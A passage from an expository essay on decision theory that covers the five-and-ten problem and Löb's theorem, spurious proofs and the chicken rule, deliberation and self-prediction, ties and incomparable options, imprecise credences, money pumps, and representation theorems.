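The arrow is the ordinary conditional of logic, which is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. If the search lasts long enough, the agent always returns 5, although one would expect it to find no proof that the five is better and so to return 10.

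The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Then

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. This is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove that conditional for every sentence P.

The proof uses a sentence similar to the one in the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L had a proof, the system could also prove that L was provable, and from these two it could prove P. The system can formalise this reasoning, so it can prove that if L is provable, P is provable. Now suppose it can also prove that if P is provable, P is true. Then it can prove that if L is provable, P is true. This is equivalent to L, so the system can prove L. It can therefore also prove that L is provable, and P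 follows.

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, sets out the three assumptions about provability that this argument relies on. First, if the system can prove a sentence, it can prove that the sentence is provable. Second, the system can prove that if a conditional and its first part are both provable, so is the second part. Third, it can prove that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that the sentence is provable.

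For the agent with the two bills, let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". The agent's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5 too, and the first half of P is true.
4. Since the agent does not return 10, the second half of P is also true, because a conditional with a false first part is true whatever its second part is.
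5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent's proof system can go through steps 1 to 5 itself, because they depend only on the code of the two programs. It can therefore prove □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
8. The agent finds this proof and returns 5.

Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, whereas this agent stops searching after a fixed time. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for systems with limited memory and speed, and used it to show how programs that reason about one another's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. So limiting the search doesn't by itself protect the agent. Searching for longer would lead to a worse result than stopping early, when the agent would return 10.

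The agent compares 5 with 0 correctly, and what it has proved is true. Its mistake is to treat "if A = 10, then U = 0" as information about what it would get by taking the ten, which the conditional does not express. That sentence is true because the agent does not return 10, and the agent can also prove "if A = 10, then U = 10", which is true as well. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of the first sentence spurious, since the agent takes the five because of a sentence that is true only because it takes the five.

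They also consider a fairer-looking agent with no default. It searches short proofs first and acts on the first proof it finds about what both acts lead to. With this simple universe it takes the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But if we replace the universe with a more complicated program that always gives the same results, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

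People seem to avoid this problem. If Kim knows that she will take the ten and tries to imagine taking the five, she may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm because she still takes the ten, whereas the program's reasoning leads to an equally absurd conclusion about taking the ten, so it takes the five.

### What the repairs cost

No real agent is completely certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail, but this uncertainty isn't enough to let it compare its options properly. Both pairs of writers use a cosmic ray to show why. To add some numbers, suppose a robot can go left for $5 or right for $10. It nearly always goes left, and it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would cost $100 to repair. It therefore expects going right to leave it with $10 − $100 = −$90, so it goes left. The value of going right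 is now well defined, but it includes the repair bill for an accident that choosing to go right wouldn't cause.

Intervening avoids this. A causal agent sets its act to "right", removes the arrow from the cosmic ray, and gets $10 however unlikely it was to go right. But someone has to supply a causal graph in which the agent's act is a single item. Soares and Fallenstein note that an accurate description of a computer would contain transistors instead, and nobody has a general rule for drawing the boundary around "the agent's act". The simplification can also leave out important information. For example, if some options take more calculation and could make the computer overheat, a graph without the transistors may have no way to represent the greater risk of overheating. An agent that intervenes also still defects against its twin.

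One can make the same move with programs. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that for each act the agent should consider a copy of itself that performs the act when it reaches this decision. The agent then compares what it can prove about how well each copy does, and takes the act of the best one. The copy that takes the ten gets $10, and no spurious proof arises. But this brings back the barrier between the agent and the world that Alexei had and Emmy lacked. A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* made that objection to a similar repair, which leaves the agent's own code out of the proof system's axioms.

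The agent could instead learn what its acts lead to by occasionally trying them at random. If it takes the ten even once in a hundred tries, it will find out that the ten is worth more. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to experiment, so Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that it does something else whenever it is too sure of its next act. Some experiments are irreversible, however. In the LessWrong discussion of *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that tries shutting itself off.

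Experiments can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a woman applies to be a security guard, and her interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If she steals only at random and very rarely, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may see no point in punishing a freak event, so she learns that she benefits from stealing. If she stole habitually, the interviewer would see that in her character and would not hire her.

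Garrabrant gives a simpler case, in which the agent plays matching pennies against a predictor and wins if the coins match. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to choose each side and picks the less likely one. As in Death in Damascus, the option the agent rarely chooses looks better only until the agent switches to it.

The remaining repair is to have the agent first look for a proof that it will perform some act and, if it finds one, do something else. People in the LessWrong discussion call this the chicken rule, because the agent is playing chicken with the universe.

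The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof. Suppose again that P is provable. P implies that taking the ten yields 0, but the system can also prove from the universe's code that taking the ten yields 10. Both can be true only if the agent does not take the ten, so the system can prove that the agent takes the five. Under the chicken rule, the agent then takes the ten and gets $10, which makes P false. A reliable system therefore cannot prove P. Garrabrant says that an agent with this rule will, given enough time, prove that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10.

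The drawback of this rule is that the agent would take the worse option, the five, if its system proved that it would take the ten. The rule also has to catch every proof of the agent's choice. Garrabrant points out that a system that generates theorems haphazardly might never prove "I take 5", yet prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and the spurious argument could then succeed. It is also not enough for the agent to ignore proofs about itself. If it has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing unless their choices match, a proof that the twin takes the five causes the same problem.

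*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* favours a rule that keeps argmax. The agent finds the largest minimum payoff it can prove for each act, then takes the act with the largest such guarantee. If it could prove that it would not take the five, it could also prove that taking the five would bring at least $1,000, since a conditional with a false first part is true. It would then take the five, contrary to the proof. So this agent can't rule out an act in advance either, and the rule needs no separate instruction to take any act the agent proves it won't take. But the rule compares only guarantees, and an act with a good chance of a large payoff may guarantee nothing.

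### Do deliberating agents have credences about their options?

Long before anyone wrote these programs, some philosophers argued that an agent should not predict its own choice while deliberating. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, while Kim is deciding between red and white wine, she cannot rationally have any credence about which she will order. Her friends can, and so can she before she starts deliberating and after she finishes. Likewise, while she is deciding whether to take the $5 bill, she would have no credence that she will take it, rather than a credence of zero.

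Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent's credences about her own acts would play no role in her decision. She considers what each act would lead to and how much she would like it, then chooses the act she likes best, however probable she thought it was. Spohn also thought that a credence should be reflected in the odds at which someone will bet, and that bets on one's own acts don't meet this condition. Suppose Kim would pay up to $3 to have red wine instead of white. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $6 and pays $10 if she orders white. She buys it and orders white, because a $4 profit is worth more to her than having red instead. She would do the same if the ticket cost $60 and paid $64, since the profit would be the same, so we can't infer her credence that she will order white from the odds she accepts.

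Hájek replies that a bet can't measure a credence if the bet interferes with the event the credence is about. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. He also thinks that credences about acts have several uses. Evidential decision theory's formula divides by the agent's credence in an act. Causal decision theory needs such credences when the agent's choice is evidence about her situation, as in Death in Damascus. In Skyrms's account, deliberation consists largely of revising them.

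Levi had an argument closer to the five-and-ten problem. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, he argued that self-prediction would make principles of rational choice useless. He thought that a rational agent who had credences about her choice would have to be certain that she would choose rationally, and therefore certain that she would not take any option the principles forbid. But Levi counted an option as available only if the agent thought she might take it. All her available options would then be permissible, so a rule such as "maximise expected utility" could never exclude any of them.

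Hájek rejects several steps in the argument. Rational people need not be certain that they are rational. Even if Kim is certain that she will make the rational choice, she may not yet know which choice that is, and she can deliberate to find out. She can also be certain that she won't order the white wine and still be able to order it. If Levi answers that an ideally rational agent would see the right choice immediately, Hájek replies that such an agent does not deliberate at all.

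The second of these replies explains how an agent can be uncertain about its choice while still calculating. It doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, where the agent starts out ignorant of its choice and finds the spurious proof by searching. A ban on credences wouldn't help that agent either, because it has none. The agent would need something to stop it from proving what it will do, such as the chicken rule.

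Hájek also objects that if agents have no credences about their own choices while deliberating, they must also lack credences about other things they link to those choices. Suppose he is choosing between going to Iraq and going to Italy, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he is choosing, he can have no credence that she will be worried. He also finds it odd that onlookers could have credences about his choice when he could not, since he has better evidence than they do, including his own inclinations.

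Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, then discovered new evidence at lunch. While she paces the garden thinking it over, it would be misleading to report her credence as 75 per cent, and she has not yet settled on another. Liu and Price think deliberation is a similar kind of updating, but they also see a deeper reason for the gap. When a landlady asks a guest whether he will have toast, he answers by considering whether to have it. If she then asks whether he expects to order toast today, she is asking the same question again. He can't answer it by studying himself as an onlooker would while he is still making up his mind.

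Liu and Price allow that someone may have a credence about her choice from earlier, tentative deliberation, and they think much of the dispute is about what to call a credence. Joyce, whom Hájek cites in support of self-prediction, agrees with Levi that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". In her reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova thinks he overlooks the most plausible version of Levi's thesis and the puzzle behind it. But the fallacy Joyce describes is enough to identify what is wrong with the five-and-ten agent, which rejects the ten on the grounds that it won't take it.

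### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Even if an agent may predict itself, there could be limits on what anyone can predict about it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that we cannot always predict a free agent's act, even if we have full information about her and her situation and she does not decide at random. Demski and Garrabrant give the simple example of an agent that does the opposite of whatever it hears predicted. This way of responding rules out any situation in which the agent hears an accurate prediction, so any predictor it meets must either make mistakes or keep quiet.

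Some writers on LessWrong think that all decisions work like this, and that the purpose of a decision is to make bad outcomes inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless the agent sends $100 million. The blackmailer predicts the agent perfectly, and releases the virus only if the agent will pay. A causal agent pays if it receives the demand, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. But if the agent's program refuses, the blackmailer never makes the demand, because the demand and the refusal cannot both occur. A fallible blackmailer might make it anyway, which would put the agent in the position that Schwarz described.

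In the LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that this reasoning makes no sense for an agent that knows its own algorithm. If the algorithm takes the ten, the reader argued, an agent that took the five would be a different agent, and there is nothing more to ask. Vladimir Nesov replied that an agent examining itself does not know what it will find, or whether its situation is real or only a possibility that a predictor is considering. The agent therefore needs a response to every result it might find, and some of those responses will make the situation impossible.

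The slogan doesn't specify which bad outcome to rule out. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly may send a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends it if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains all this.

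Once the letter has arrived, paying implies that there is no scandal, and refusing implies that there is one. An evidential agent wants to rule out the scandal, so it pays. But agents that pay nearly always get the letter, and lose 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average. Agents that refuse get it only when there is a scandal, and lose 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million on average. The chance of a scandal is the same for both. Refusing prevents the letter from arriving when there is no scandal, which is when the agent would have paid for nothing.

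To choose between ruling out one outcome and ruling out the other, we had to compare 100.2 with 0.6. This is still maximisation, but over programs or policies instead of acts. We score each program by the outcomes that remain possible when the agent runs it. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, another LessWrong post, calls this the external view. An updateless agent always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so it is hard to make sense of what it would have won by taking two. Someone outside the problem can instead compare it with a different agent that takes both, because both scenarios are consistent.

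An agent that has to decide for itself must still work out which outcomes each of its possible responses would leave consistent, including the responses it won't give. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent did this by proof. Returning 5 also made an outcome inconsistent, but that outcome was the one in which the agent had $10.

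## What does taking the highest-valued option leave unsettled?

The program that took $5 instead of $10 never compared the two bills fairly. Even an agent that compares all its options correctly may find that no single option comes first. Two options may tie, as Kim's garden and porch do when the chance of rain is one third. There may be no highest score, or the agent may be unable to rank some options against others.

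### Ties

A hungry ass stands between two equally good bales of hay, finds no reason to prefer either, and starves. The story is a parody of the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan's view that the will cannot break a deadlock between two courses that seem equally good, and can only suspend judgement until circumstances change. An ass that used argmax would rule out standing still, because either bale scores higher than starving. Argmax would return both bales, leaving open only which one to eat.

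In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. People choose when they decide for reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent between the options, like a shopper taking one of several identical soup cans. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that picking is pervasive and that life in a commercial society would be much harder if people always tried to choose.

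In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch or a brute desire, and from holding a lottery such as a coin toss. If the shopper tosses a coin, she still has to pick which can is heads, with no reason to prefer one assignment to the other. Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The shopper can justify taking one of the cans, because she wants soup, but she can't justify taking this particular one.

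How an agent picks between tied options can affect what it gets. The two copies of Kim who had to give different letters could be sure of their $10 only if both picked the same mapping from numbers to letters, because each mapping's score is calculated on the assumption that both copies follow it. If each tossed her own coin to pick between the tied mappings, they would win $5 on average.

A single person acting at different times can have the same problem. If Kim picks the garden when she orders the furniture and the porch when she writes the invitations, she gets neither of the tied options. To avoid this, she has to remember what she picked or use a rule that gives the same answer each time.

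### When no option is best

Suppose Kim names a positive whole number *n* and receives 1 − 1/*n* units of utility. Naming 2 gets her 0.5, and naming 100 gets her 0.99. Naming *n* + 1 always gets her more than naming *n*, so no number is best and argmax returns nothing. According to the criterion claim, her choice is irrational whichever number she names. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, a post on LessWrong, points out that "What would a utility maximiser do?" has no answer in such cases, although economists and game theorists often assume that agents maximise utility.

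Kim would have a best option if naming a larger number carried a small penalty. If she lost 0.0001 for each unit of *n*, she would receive 1 − 1/*n* − 0.0001*n*, which is highest at *n* = 100, where it equals 0.98. The puzzle therefore requires that naming a larger number carry no penalty.

Even without a best number, Kim can sensibly aim for a large one. By naming a million, she gets within a millionth of the most she could hope for. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) consider someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the utility of a longer life keeps rising but never passes some limit, "pick a large number" is useful advice, though vague. If utility rises in proportion to length, there is no such limit, and "large" has meaning only relative to an arbitrary threshold. Arntzenius and colleagues would then rank the choices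 instead of asking which one is rational. Asking for two years is better than asking for one, and asking for three is better still.

An agent that improves its plan one step at a time faces a different danger. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) retells a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Kim must decide when to drink a bottle of EverBetter wine, which keeps improving forever. On any given day, she would do better to wait until tomorrow. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on the first day. If the wine stopped improving after ten years, waiting whenever the next day would be better would lead her to open it at its best.

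Arntzenius and colleagues construct a similar case in which the agent can make all her choices at once. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. Above all she wants to stay, and after that to have as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to consider each piece on its own. If she takes only finitely many others, taking this one gets her more apple at no risk. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, and taking this one still gets her more apple. Eve therefore takes every piece, and God expels her.

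Each step is a dominance argument, since taking the piece is better whatever Eve does about the other pieces. This reasoning would be sound in a finite problem. If someone with a finite wardrobe has trousers that improve every outfit, her best outfit must include them, because she could improve any outfit without them by switching to them. That proof assumes there is a best outfit. Eve has no best set of pieces, because she can improve any finite set by adding another piece, and every infinite set is worse than taking nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require people to take their dominant options in infinite cases. If Eve can decide about all the pieces at once, she should take some large finite number of them.

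Suppose instead that she decides about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself irrevocably to stop after a million pieces, she can stay in the Garden. The binding has to be perfect, because if she had even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would almost surely take infinitely many. Merely intending to stop isn't enough, because when she reaches the million-and-first piece, taking it looks better than refusing it.

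If Eve cannot bind herself, and is certain that taking one piece will not affect what she does about the others, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 cannot influence the others, so he should tell Eve to take piece 37. An evidential decision theorist might disagree, because advisor 37's refusal would be evidence that similar advisors refuse too, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists. They say that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He argues that excusing a decision rule whenever the only agents it leads to disaster are those who cannot bind themselves would have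 surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory.

### Options that the agent cannot rank

Kim has a place at a law school and a place to study the clarinet. She prefers neither, but she doesn't think they are equally good. If they were tied for her, a $100 scholarship from the law school should make her prefer law. She would welcome the $100, but she still couldn't rank law against music. This small-improvement test shows that the two options were not tied for her. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) reverses the test by making one option slightly worse. This breaks the tie if someone is indifferent between the options, but a preferential gap, his term for Kim's situation, remains after at least some small losses.

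She can't represent a gap by giving the two options the same utility. In an example from the essay *Why Not Subagents?*, someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, so those two would have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

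The economist Amartya Sen separated two standards that coincide when an agent can rank everything:

- An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other available option.
- An option is *maximal* if no available option is better.

Law and music are both maximal for Kim, but neither is optimal. Gray's lecture slides on Sen's view, *Optimization and Maximization*, give an example with three options: saving a life, winning a sum of money, and winning a slightly larger sum. If someone cannot rank saving the life against winning either sum, no option is optimal. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are maximal, but winning the smaller sum is not. So she can rule out the smaller sum even though she has no best option. Likewise, an ass that couldn't rank its bales could still rule out starving.

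Sen calls taking a maximal option "maximising", which demands less than argmax does. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he emphasises that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. If the law school wants an answer by Friday, Kim must accept or decline by then. In a later paper, *Reason and Justice*, he contrasts maximising with a widely used approach to ethics that treats reasoning as incomplete until it reaches a conclusion at least as satisfactory as every other.

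The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that options like Kim's must be incomparable. She thinks two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good, and she calls this relation parity. Law is obviously better for Kim than a terrible clarinet course. If that course were improved in tiny steps until it was as good as the one that offered her a place, it would be odd for one tiny improvement to make it impossible to compare with law, so Chang concludes that the two are comparable throughout. This affects how Kim should understand her predicament, but it doesn't give her a best option, because if law and music are on a par, both are still maximal and neither is optimal.

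van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out the conditions under which the small-improvement test and two variants of it reveal incomplete rankings. They found that these arguments need not make rational choice impossible, and suggest that they threaten it only if the underlying ranking is complete.

However, gaps make it harder to compare gambles. Suppose a fair coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes holds Kim's place to study law and which holds her place to study music. Someone then adds $100 to the left envelope, and she may take one. Both envelopes give her an even chance of law or music, but the left adds $100, so it seems better. But if she could see inside, she would be choosing between law plus $100 and music, or between music plus $100 and law, and she has no preference in either case. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*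 argues that she must still prefer the left envelope, because it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. The opposing principle permits her not to prefer it, because however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the contents of the left envelope to the contents of the right. Two people can therefore accept all of Kim's gaps and still disagree about which options are maximal.

### Credences that are not single numbers

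An agent's beliefs can also prevent it from ranking its options. Suppose Kim has seen conflicting forecasts and can say only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. Her credences are then imprecise, and a range of probabilities represents them better than any single number. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins $10 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Measuring utility in dollars, with *p* as the probability of rain, the bet is worth

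10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

The bet's expected value is −4 when *p* is 0.3 and 4 when *p* is 0.7. Declining is worth 0, so the bet is better than declining for some values of *p* in the range and worse for others. The two options aren't tied either. If they were, adding $1 to every outcome of the bet would make it better than declining, but its expected value would still range from −3 to 5.

Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one credence in the range. Kim may therefore bet, which is best when *p* is above 0.5, or decline, which is best when *p* is below 0.5. A more permissive rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option is better on every credence, so it also permits both. The worst-case rule compares the lowest expected utility of each option, which is −4 for betting and 0 for declining, and so requires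 her to decline.

To see how the first two rules differ, suppose Kim cannot decline for free. She has to bet $10 on rain, bet $10 against it, or pay $1 to be excused.

| Option | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | E-admissibility | Maximality | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | −4 | 0 | 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Excluded |
| Bet against rain | 4 | 0 | −4 | Permitted | Permitted | Excluded |
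| Pay $1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Excluded | Permitted | Required |

Whatever the probability of rain, at least one of the bets is worth $0 or more, so paying $1 is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits paying, because neither bet is better than paying at every probability in the range. The worst-case rule requires paying, because losing $1 is better than the worst case of betting, which is choosing a bet worth −$4.

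The disagreement about paying disappears if Kim can toss a fair coin to choose between the bets. Her expected utility is then 0 whatever the probability of rain, which is better than paying $1, so all three rules exclude paying. But E-admissibility and maximality still permit either bet as well as the coin toss.

The worst-case rule restores argmax by giving each option a single score and choosing the option with the highest. That score depends only on the least favourable credence in the range, so Kim would decline the $10 bet even if her range were 0.49 to 0.99, over which the bet is worth between −0.2 and 9.8.

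### Should the agent complete its ranking?

A defender of maximising could say that Kim has not finished deliberating, and that she should settle on a precise credence, decide how law compares with music, and then take the highest-ranked option. She can always do this in principle, because any consistent ranking with gaps can be extended to a complete one, but there are many ways to extend it. If Kim settles on a credence of 0.55, the bet is worth 1 and she takes it, whereas at 0.45 it is worth −1 and she declines. Her evidence doesn't favour either credence, so she has to choose one arbitrarily, just as she would otherwise have had to choose an option.

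The defender therefore needs to show that there is something wrong with having gaps. A money-pump argument tries to show this by describing a series of trades that would leave the agent worse off for certain. Gustafsson presents one against incomplete preferences. Applied to Kim, it goes as follows:

1. She has the law school place, and a trader offers to swap it for the music place. She doesn't prefer law, so it seems she may accept.
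2. If she accepts, the trader offers to give the law school place back in exchange for the music place and $100. The gap between law and music survives a loss of $100, so it seems she may accept this too.
3. If she accepts both swaps, she has the law school place she started with and $100 less.

Kim may foresee the second offer without knowing how she will respond to it. Gustafsson argues that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, unless the agent's preferences or credences are already irrational. Neither swap looks irrational on its own, which suggests that the gap in Kim's preferences is irrational.

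But the pump does not force Kim to lose anything. Gustafsson acknowledges that she could keep the music place, in which case the trader would merely have exchanged one place for the other. He claims that there are also compelling money pumps against incomplete preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions and are not mathematical proofs. The essay considers one of the crucial assumptions probably false.

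In Satan's apple, Eve has no gaps in her preferences, but *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* shows that agents in such cases are vulnerable to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. If so, vulnerability to a money pump does not always show what is wrong with an agent's preferences, or even that something is wrong with them.

Kim can also avoid the loss by comparing whole plans. She can keep the law school place, swap once, or swap twice. Swapping twice leaves her $100 worse off than keeping it, so she excludes that plan at the start and picks one of the other two. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule is meant to ensure that an agent is never forced into a loss, never accepts a sure loss voluntarily, and never passes up a sure gain.

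Someone with imprecise credences can pass up a sure gain by judging bets one at a time. Suppose Kim is offered a bet that wins $11 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Given her imprecise credences, each bet has an expected value between −$3.70 and $4.70, so maximality permits her to decline each one, and the worst-case rule requires her to. But accepting both would bring her $1 whatever the weather. If she compares plans covering both bets, both rules exclude declining both. The worst-case rule then requires her to accept both, while maximality also permits her to accept just one.

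Jesse Clifton and a co-author write on the Effective Altruism Forum that an agent with imprecise credences can use Dynamic Strong Maximality to find the permissible plans, and then "you just pick one". She could pick using a further principle, such as the worst-case rule or one that minimises her greatest possible regret. They point out that avoiding sure losses does not by itself require either this procedure or choosing a precise credence and maximising with it.

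Gustafsson's argument raises a difficulty for this kind of planning. When the trader makes the second offer, Kim still has no preference between the music place and the law school place with $100 less. If taking the offer would not be irrational in itself, Gustafsson would ask what stops her from completing the series. Her memory of the plan could be enough. Unlike someone who planned to stay sober at a bar but now prefers to drink, Kim has no preference to resist. She has to pick anyway, and she can do so by following her plan. If she forgot that she had given up the law school place, she could still lose the $100.

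A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that an agent who plans still completes her ranking, only at the first step. Once Kim picks the plan to swap once, she behaves like someone who ranked music above law from the start. That is true for this series of offers, but she hasn't discovered that she prefers music. If the trader had found her on another day, she could have picked the plan to keep the law school place without having changed her mind about either career.

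## Can every way of choosing be described as maximising something?

Observers can often find a ranking, or even a full set of credences and utilities, that fits what someone does, as the commenter did for Kim. The representation theorems state conditions under which such a description exists.

### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries with known probabilities. Its four axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if Kim prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, she ranks some lottery between *A* and *C* above *B* and another below it. Independence requires that if she prefers *A* to *B*, she also prefers a given chance of *A* to the same chance of *B*, provided the rest of the lottery is the same. If her preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function, unique apart from its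 zero point and unit, such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

The party example illustrates the proof. Kim's utility of 80 for the porch in sun means that she finds it as good as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of a sunny garden party and a 0.2 chance of a rained-out one. Her utility of 40 for the porch in rain means the same with a 0.4 chance of the sunny garden party. Independence allows her to replace each outcome with its equivalent lottery. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the porch is therefore as good as a 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 chance of a sunny garden party. The garden gives her a 0.7 chance of one, so she prefers the garden. These chances are the expected utilities of the porch and the garden, 68 and 70, divided by 100.

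Leonard Savage (1954) did not assume that probabilities were known. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state. Breaking a sixth egg into an omelette, for example, gives a bigger omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage proved that if someone's preferences between acts meet his axioms, those preferences determine a single probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. The probabilities come from preferences between bets, an idea that Ramsey had used in 1926. Suppose someone wants a prize and doesn't otherwise care how a coin lands. If she is indifferent between getting the prize on heads and getting it on tails, her credence in each is 0.5.

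In Jeffrey's theory, the agent has preferences between propositions, and acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. If her preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, there are credences and utilities that represent her as maximising evidential expected utility, but the credences usually aren't unique. The same preferences might fit a credence of 0.5 in rain with one set of utilities and a credence of 0.6 with another.

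According to the survey *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, such theorems provide the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational choices maximise subjective expected utility. But Buchak distinguishes two readings of that principle. It could mean "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" or "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximise". Meeting the axioms is equivalent only to the second, which someone could satisfy without ever consulting a utility function.

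### Why a description is not a calculation

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and thinks a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, because it takes only his preferences as input.

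The same gap affects the argument that we ought to be expected utility maximisers because our preferences ought to meet the axioms, and anyone whose preferences meet them can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. Meacham and Weisberg answer with the example of Jones, who pours a glass of good whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. If his preferences as a whole match those of some puritanical maximiser, he meets every axiom but fails to maximise his own expected utility.

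The argument needs a further premise, that the credences and utilities in the representation are the ones the agent really has. Meacham and Weisberg see no evidence for this as a claim about psychology. Defining "credence" and "utility" as whatever the theorem produces would make it true, but then everyone who has credences and utilities maximises automatically, and advising them to maximise is empty. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) agrees that the theorems give no indication that the constructed probabilities match the agent's degrees of belief.

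Many economists accept this. On their behavioural interpretation, "Kim prefers the garden" means only that she does or would choose it, and utilities are a convenient way to summarise such choices. Thoma (2021) defends this interpretation in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. The interpretation lets the same theory cover careful deliberation, habit and impulse, and researchers have applied the theory to rats and pigeons. Most philosophers want preferences to be mental states that explain choices, as Kim's desire for coffee explains why she picks up the mug. Thoma replies that the preferences in a formal model are too specific to be ordinary desires. They concern things like drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. People often choose for good reasons without having an attitude towards anything so detailed.

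### Other descriptions of the same choices

Even if we want to read a calculation off Kim's choices, several will fit. Zynda showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that preferences which fit expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change how the agent combines those beliefs with utilities. In his example, each probability *p* becomes a degree of belief *b* = 9*p* + 1, and the agent scores an option by adding up *b* × U − U over the states. The total is always nine times the expected utility, so the agent ranks the options in the same order.

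*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, sets out this example with several others. Here are four descriptions of Kim's choice at a 0.3 chance of rain:

| Description | Degree of belief in sun | Degree of belief in rain | Garden | Porch | Indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 | 68 | 53 |
| Zynda's rule | 7.3 | 3.7 | 630 | 612 | 477 |
| Utilities that depend on the weather | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 68 | 53 |
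| Buchak's rule with the square | about 0.84 | about 0.55 | 70 | 68 | 53 |

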